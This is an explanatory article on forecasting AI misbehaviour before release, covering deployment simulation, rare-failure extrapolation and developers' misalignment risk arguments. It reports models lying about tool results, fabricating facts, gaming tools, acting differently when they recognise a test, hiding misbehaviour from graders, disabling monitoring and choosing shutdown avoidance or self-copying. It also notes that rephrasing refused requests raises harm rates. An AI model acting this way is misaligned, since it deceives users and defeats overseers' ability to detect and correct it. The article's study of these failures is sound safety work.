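Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what the model's tools had returned.

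OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts covering three changes from one model to the next. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as predictions.

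Predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual evaluation, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven.

Extremist content accounts for much of this gap. No model produced any on the difficult prompts, so that test showed no change three times and was wrong each time. Without extremism, simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. But missing extremism is still a weakness of the usual test, because the actual rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

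Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were true predictions. Williams and colleagues registered a first set publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then improved the simulator and registered a second set on 20 April, when people were already using GPT-5.4. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the second set is a fair test of the method, but it could not have informed the launch. The list of misbehaviours, the measurement period and the scoring rule stayed the same throughout.

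Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made simulation look worse. One mistake was a GPT-5.2 rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Simulation still scored better than the difficult prompts after the corrections (p = 0.047), but they no longer treat that result as confirmation of their hypothesis because they changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

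### Against the last model's rates

The hardest method for simulation to beat was the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat it on the log score, averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it did not. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The p-value for the March forecasts was almost the same, 0.64.

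Three kinds of misbehaviour largely determined the result of the comparison. Simulation had its largest advantage on lying about tools, but it had a slightly larger disadvantage on fabricated facts and also did worse on calculator hacking.

Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours simulation because the 11 kinds are by definition the ones for which the previous rate was badly wrong, and nobody knows before release which kinds those will be.

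Before release, a team can see where the simulated rate differs from the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of about two or more for six kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
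| Stating in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Previous rate |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |

The simulation's forecast was closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's record three times and further away three times. It predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools, which anyone relying on GPT-5.2's record would have missed. But in all three cases where it was further away, it predicted a large improvement and was too optimistic, and in two of them the real rate went up.

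A forecast that matches the last model's rate adds little to what the developer already knew. One that differs may be very useful or badly wrong, so the developer should look more closely at the flagged replies and the simulator. Based on this small sample, a predicted rise deserves more trust than a predicted fall, but the sample contains only one large predicted rise.

Running the old model through the same simulator can remove some errors. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, so the fair reading was that little would change. Comparing the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have wrongly suggested an improvement, because the simulator underestimated harassment for both models. GPT-5.4's real rate was 63.4.

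A small company also has too few conversations to compare versions reliably. The supplier's pilot produced eight false refund promises in 20,000 conversations. If the new version produced 12 in as many conversations, the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise, the supplier would need roughly 200,000 conversations with each version.

### Calculator hacking

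In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something, so a user may wrongly believe that the answer rests on a source. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would almost vanish in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

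To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same as in real use, so the test environment seemed to cause the remaining gap between simulated and real rates. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users, which isolates the effect of changes in what people ask.

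Most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the simulator ran the model through different software than the live product uses, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so its rate plausibly depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the browser.

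This problem is easier to fix than changing use would have been, since engineers can improve a simulator but can't control what people ask. However, a developer can run this check on a new model only after release, when there are real conversations to compare. The four models were also similar products released within about seven months of each other. A new tool or a much more capable model could change people's requests far more, and old conversations would not contain the new requests.

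Even the previous model's rate is less stable than it seems. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to smooth out these swings, but later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

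The simulator was better at discovering calculator hacking than at estimating its rate. Williams and colleagues' audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. A few clear examples are enough for discovery, but a good rate estimate requires the behaviour to appear as often in simulation as in real use. The evidence on discovery is thin because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

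An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000. That conclusion assumes that the audit always catches any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one discovery can't establish that.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

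Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, forecasts based on test results will be too optimistic. Replaying real conversations should reduce this bias, since most of the text comes from real users.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test for behaviour its developers don't want), and for any thoughts about graders or monitors.

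| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| Reasoning mentions graders or monitors | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misjudged often involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

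The near-100% figures show that the tests are recognisable, but they don't show how often the model thinks about being tested. On mathematics competition problems, the separate copy recognised 99.9% of transcripts as tests, but the model's reasoning mentioned graders or monitors in only 1.5% of them. Such thoughts were most common in alignment tests, where they distort the results most.

Models also mention being tested during real use, when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, according to a reply to the forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues. If the simulator's tools fail less often than real ones, models could mention being tested slightly less often in the simulator than in real use.

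### Forecasting what coding agents will do

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on files, networks and earlier tool results, which researchers often can't fully recreate. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm they are trying to forecast, such as deleted data.

OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to write the tools' responses. This model has access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. To check the realism, researchers asked a judge model to pick the real transcript from pairs containing one real and one simulated. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the judge picked the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50%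 expected from guessing.

OpenAI has already checked one forecast about agents against real use. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a simulation of coding work by the company's own staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it saw an increase similar in size to the one predicted.

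The simulation predicted that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, would show severe misbehaviour less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that graders flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but there are two other reasons to doubt the prediction.

Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI gives less weight to the last comparison because several models had done the original work. It also repeated the analysis on tasks where neither model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check accounts only for awareness that the models put into words.

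Flags may also have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour is harder for the graders to detect. They judge misbehaviour largely from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Astra probably does misbehave less, since it also did better on several tests that measured its actions, but the simulation alone can't show how much less.

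The problem seems to be growing. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The table above shows a close match between real and simulated use only for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, so developers need to measure the match again for each new model.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

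Few people outside an AI company can see its users' conversations. The best-tested substitute is WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Comparing two models using the forecasts from these conversations correctly identified the better-behaved one 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

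Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Using WildChat conversations, they found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original conversations came from much older models. But the forecasts had a wide margin of error, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm that a developer had halved the rate of a failure.

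Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in predicting misconduct such as lying rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader needs to know how sure the model was.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour closely linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools or promising to keep working in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few extreme misses probably produce most of that figure, since the six make up most of the group whose average error was 3.6. It is fairly clear that the errors arise because few of the sampled conversations resemble long tasks with many tools. About two-thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only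 of a greeting. The test judged the predictions against ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may be biased towards other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to address the concern. Better evidence comes from Petri, a testing tool built by Anthropic, a rival developer, which ranked the 11 models common to both studies in almost the same order. However, the two methods may agree only because both mainly detect everyday failures, such as invented facts, rather than the rare, serious ones that Petri's designers meant it to find.

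### Graders, private data and the next scorecard

A forecast can match the measured rate while both are wrong, because the same grader produces both numbers. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools, it would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, leaving the multiplicative error unchanged. The graders therefore need a separate check against human labels.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports such a check for the monitor that labels coding work. The monitor gave the same rating as people 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts they had rated severe, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. To imitate a type of misbehaviour nobody had thought of, researchers removed the description of one type from the monitor's instructions. It then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. It still gave 95% of them at least the next-lower rating, but people mainly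 reviewed cases the monitor had rated severe. A new kind of misbehaviour could therefore be common in the simulation and still go unnoticed.

Changes made to the data before grading can also mislead graders. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations made some of GPT-5.5's accurate statements look like fabrications. An outside auditor would need access to the conversations to look for such errors. For now, the public can read the registered forecasts and the final rates, but has to trust OpenAI on the steps in between, including data preparation and grading.

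A forecaster's track record also requires someone to compare predictions with real rates after every release. The GPT-5.5 card gave predicted rates in April 2026 and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI said it had changed its simulator too much to compare those predictions fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize such checks for later models. Improving the simulator was reasonable, but a developer could still make the comparison by keeping the old version and running it once more after release.

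For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI instead reported how well the new simulator reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct. This shows that the simulator had come to imitate ordinary chat fairly closely. The comparison doesn't test a forecast, because it leaves out any change in what people ask the new model.

In the same card, OpenAI predicts that forbidden sexual content will rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful mental health responses will fall by about 40%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many kinds of misbehavior at once. With 20 kinds, up to two could pass that test by chance, so no single predicted change deserves much weight until OpenAI publishes the real rates.

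Similar predictions from other developers would be hard to compare with OpenAI's unless the companies used the same list of misbehaviours, graders and method of sampling conversations. Companies also have different rules about forbidden content, so a higher rate may only reflect a stricter rule. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public chats predict their own models' behaviour. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and nobody yet knows whether their conversations predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

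## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Replaying past conversations can only measure failures common enough to turn up in the replay. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per query, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99.9% of the time, yet a billion queries after release will produce roughly 1,000 cases. By the 3/n rule, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000. Developers can estimate rarer failures by extrapolating from near misses in the test, or by deliberately making the failure more frequent and correcting the estimate for that.

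### The 10,000-year flood

Dutch engineers have had to extrapolate like this since 1953, when a storm surge killed 1,835 people. Until then, builders had generally set the height of dikes by adding about a metre to the highest sea level on record. A government committee decided instead that the sea should exceed the dikes' design level only once in 10,000 years on average. The committee had about 70 years of records, according to *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models* (van den Brink, 2005).

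Engineers calculate such levels with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of curve, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values, much as averages tend to follow a bell curve. In the Gumbel type, each tenfold increase in the waiting time raises the level by about the same amount. If the sea reaches 3 metres once in ten years and 4 metres once in 100, it will reach 6 metres about once in 10,000. These points form a straight line when waiting time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Of the other two types, one curves upwards from this line without limit and the other levels off towards a maximum.

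A century of records gives little information about the bend in the line. Van den Brink used a simple climate model to simulate 5,336 years of North Sea weather and split them into 46 records of 116 years, about as long as the real record at the port of Delfzijl. The estimates of the 10,000-year surge from these records ranged from 4.5 to 17 metres, with a median of 8.5 metres. The real record gave 5.8 metres. Estimating the surge to within 10% would take about 1,000 years of records. The simulations also gave some evidence of a separate kind of severe storm, rarer than once in 250 years, that largely determined the most extreme winds. Most centuries would contain no such storm, and a line fitted to their records would be too low.

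In *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, De Valk and van den Brink (2025) identify the shape of the curve as the main source of error. They therefore take the shape from more than 8,000 years of simulated weather and use real measurements only for the typical height and spread of high waters, which a century of data is enough to estimate fairly well.

### A line through the ten worst queries

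*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, applied extreme value theory to language models. A model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer the next time. The chance that a particular query produces the bad output is its elicitation probability. Even if all 1,000 queries in a test end in refusals, some will have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest of these serve as the high-water marks.

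The method has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. The i-th highest gets an estimated survival of S = i/(m + 1), the share of all queries that would score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. To forecast for n queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

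About one query in n has an elicitation probability above the resulting value, which serves as the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose the electricity supplier tries 1,000 times in testing to make its model reveal another customer's address, and every attempt fails. Suppose also that the ten highest scores lie on a line, with elicitation probabilities rising from 0.01% for the tenth-highest to 0.1% for the highest. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4.

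| Query | Share scoring at least as high | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-highest in the test | 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| Highest in the test | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| Forecast worst of 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| Forecast worst of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by three quarters. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 2% chance of revealing an address, and someone who sent that query 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one. The forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the line had run from 0.01% to 0.2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 6%.

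The same line shows how common dangerous queries are. In this example, about one query in 7 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

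### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. For four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

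Another experiment tested for misaligned choices in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions under about 100,000 generated system prompts (standing instructions that give a model a role, such as medical assistant). One option in each question was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. Here the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

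The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so 1 would be a perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a danger level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad output | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
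| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

For the worst misuse query, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. But with an average error as large as 50, its misses were severe. Even if every forecast within a factor of ten had been wrong by the full ten, the other 28% would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average to produce that error.

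Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set, the line predicted this 75% of the time. This experiment is probably the best evidence for the method, though its forecasts covered sets at most 100 times the size of the test set.

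The small errors for misaligned choices are less impressive than they look, because many of the highest probabilities were already large and a forecast can't exceed 100%. Where no system prompt in the test had produced a probability of 50% or more, the line was off by 14 percentage points on average and the log-normal forecast by 18. When the researchers combined answers across ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and an open-ended task.

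### When the line bends

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They used a test set to forecast the highest probability, for any prompt in a larger set, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts.

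They trace the error to three causes. Random variation in which queries the test includes tends to push the forecast up, which may explain why two-thirds of the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. A tail that isn't straight pushes it up or down, depending on which way it bends. Missing a rare kind of query pushes it down, as missing the rare storms would in the Dutch records. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model stop refusing. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. If common queries carry no information about the rare ones, no way of fitting the line can correct the forecast.

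Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They train it until its highest scores on a small set of inputs correctly predict its highest scores on a large one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced the error about threefold for one small model. However, the training inputs presumably have to include some of the rare kind, so the method offers little protection against kinds of attack that nobody has collected examples of yet.

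Checking whether a tail is straight takes far more data than ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the toxicity of four open models' answers. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make extreme answers much more common relative to moderately bad ones. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank 30-fold, to almost nothing. A standard test of fit had not caught the false result. After Zhou corrected for toxicity scores being capped at 1, all four tails looked close to the Gumbel type. This mildly supports a straight line, though it concerns the toxicity of single answers, not elicitation probabilities.

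A forecast can also fail by extrapolating too far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set more than about 1,000 times as large as the test, because checking a forecast means running as many queries as it covers. The supplier's line would put the worst of a billion queries at 29%, but a billion is a million times the size of the test, and a bend in the line too slight to notice in the test could make that figure badly wrong.

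Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. But real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt queries that fail and copy ones that work.

### Making rare failures common

For a single query, a developer can avoid extrapolation altogether. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that refuses less often. They collect answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful one a weight that corrects for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With k answers, the estimate is

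(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the chance that the original model writes x, and q(x) is the chance that the unsafe version does.

Suppose the original model has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer, and the unsafe version has a one-in-ten chance. About 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.1, or a thousandth of a case, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, which is one in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

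In practice, weights vary from answer to answer, and a few very large ones can ruin the estimate. Angell and colleagues can keep the two models similar by blending them, or by having the unsafe version write only the opening words and the original model write the rest. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When the models answered each request once, four of them each gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, those four had each given at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the requests. A benchmark that samples one answer per prompt would miss nearly all of these failures.

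The wording of a request mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. One request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated one-in-8-million chance of a harmful answer as first written, and a 28% chance in its worst rephrasing. Picking the worst of 25 favors a high figure, and the one-in-8-million estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but a direct check on 100 requests found the same pattern. When each version was tried 100 times, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the worst rephrasings. A user who rewords a refused request may therefore get a harmful answer much sooner than random sampling suggests.

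*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many replies at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method copies partial replies that seem to be heading for a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the replies' weights so that the total probability stays the same. On a task where a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries, the method's better versions came within 5% of the reference rate when averaged over 40 runs, while the method of Angell and colleagues was 35% too high. However, individual runs varied by more than the estimate itself, and the gain over ordinary sampling was only about twofold.

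The advantage is clearer when a developer later widens its definition of harm, because an unsafe version tuned to the old definition may rarely produce the newly included answers. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the rate by 58%. Three of the four versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%.

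Searching for rare inputs is harder than sampling rare answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied very small models in which between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion led to a chosen word. For the rarest words, methods that oversample promising inputs often found no input that produced the word and returned an estimate of zero, which could be mistaken for proof of safety. Methods that work on the model's internal activity avoided the zeros but introduced biases. One of them tended to overestimate, and it scored best when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily, but usually not when it penalised both kinds of error about equally.

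Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents one that needs only prompts and responses, and applies it to extreme use of computing resources by 12 models, including two frontier models. Automated attack tools can also find such failures, but they don't show how probable they are. The new method does, but for prompts drawn from a mix that another language model helps to define. The resulting probability is useful for predicting real failures only if real prompts resemble that mix.

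Oversampling and extrapolation can be combined, as Angell and colleagues suggest. Oversampling makes it practical to measure the elicitation probabilities of the tested queries, and the line then extends them to untested queries. The team's own forecast for unseen queries was accurate, but it used the observed probabilities without a line, so it could not predict a probability higher than any observed in the test. The team also split rephrasings at random between the test and the later set, so both probably contained versions of the same requests.

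Schwarzer and Niekum warn that oversampling may be dangerous with agents, even during a test, because it deliberately causes many severe failures, whereas extrapolation can work from near misses. Angell and colleagues have so far tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For longer exchanges, they would also have to simulate how users respond.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, with real queries as the test set. If the supplier can score all of its million conversations a month, a forecast for the next year has to extend the line only twelvefold, instead of 12,000-fold from the original 1,000 test queries. The supplier can also compare each month's worst score with the line. A score far above it would suggest that customers or attackers have started asking something new.

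## Inferring a new model's safety from earlier models

Testers estimate how often rare failures occur from failures or near misses they can score. A model that deliberately worked against its developers might produce neither, because it would also hide the evidence. Developers therefore also argue that if none of their earlier models turned out to be dangerous in this way, the next one probably isn't either.

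### Anthropic's argument in steps

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on this reasoning. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. One risk it assesses is misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic is concerned that a misaligned model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them in ways that cause serious harm later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

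The worst case is misalignment that is severe, appears across a wide range of inputs (Anthropic calls this "pervasive"), and is unknown to the developer. Anthropic judges this "very unlikely" in the new models. The first of its four supporting claims is that experience with its earlier models suggests such misalignment is "unlikely". That claim has three premises:

1. Anthropic trained its earlier, less capable models in similar ways, so the new ones should resemble them.
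2. Anthropic would have noticed severe pervasive misalignment in the earlier models.
3. It noticed none.

The second premise depends on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) began its case with what to expect based on prior models. The August version begins with the claim about covert capabilities, which is better because a clean record is weak evidence of safety if the models could have hidden their misbehavior.

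Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop that harm. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, so its low estimate of this risk depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment doesn't exist.

### What finding nothing is worth

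Let p be the probability that a model is misaligned before anyone looks, and d the chance that the developer would notice if it were. If a safe model never looks misaligned, Bayes' theorem gives

P(misaligned given nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned, so p is 5%. If the developer notices 80% of the misaligned models, ten go unnoticed among the 960 that seem fine, or about 1%. If the developer notices only 20%, 40 go unnoticed among 990, or about 4%.

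| Probability before looking | After finding nothing, if detection was 95% likely | 80% likely | 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 25.5% |

If a search would detect existing misalignment with probability d, finding nothing multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 − d. A clean record is therefore evidence against misalignment, but how strong it is depends on how thorough the search was. A developer who wants a clean record to cut the odds tenfold has to show that its search would have caught 90% of cases.

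These figures apply to the model that the developer examined, and extending them to a new model requires an estimate of how likely the two are to be alike. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the new model is like the old one in this respect, and that otherwise it has the original 5% risk. With 80% detection, its risk is 0.9 × 1.04% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 1.4%. If the chance of similarity is only 50%, the risk is about 3%. With 20% detection, the corresponding risks are 4.1% and 4.5%, so similarity makes little difference when the old model's record barely lowers the estimated risk. A new training method could also be riskier than the old ones. If a dissimilar model had a 20% risk instead of 5%, the 1.4% figure would roughly double to 2.9%.

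Even a long record of safe models gives limited evidence that the next one is safe. If 15 earlier models were all certainly safe, the misalignment rate among such models could still be as high as about 20% by the 3/n rule. A developer who starts from a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned therefore needs other reasons for that figure.

Several lines of evidence also don't help much if they can all fail for the same reason. Passing three independent checks that each catch 80% of misaligned models would reduce a 5% risk of misalignment to 0.04%. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could defeat all three, the risk falls only to about 0.56%, which is 13 times as high. This matters for Anthropic's case because its other supporting claims, which draw on experiments, the training process and alignment tests, also depend to some extent on noticing misalignment.

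### How similar the models are

Anthropic's first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4, set conditions that a later model had to meet before the report's conclusions could apply to it (Anthropic, 2025). Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Conditions like these make it possible to test the claim that models were "trained in similar ways", although someone still has to choose which differences matter.

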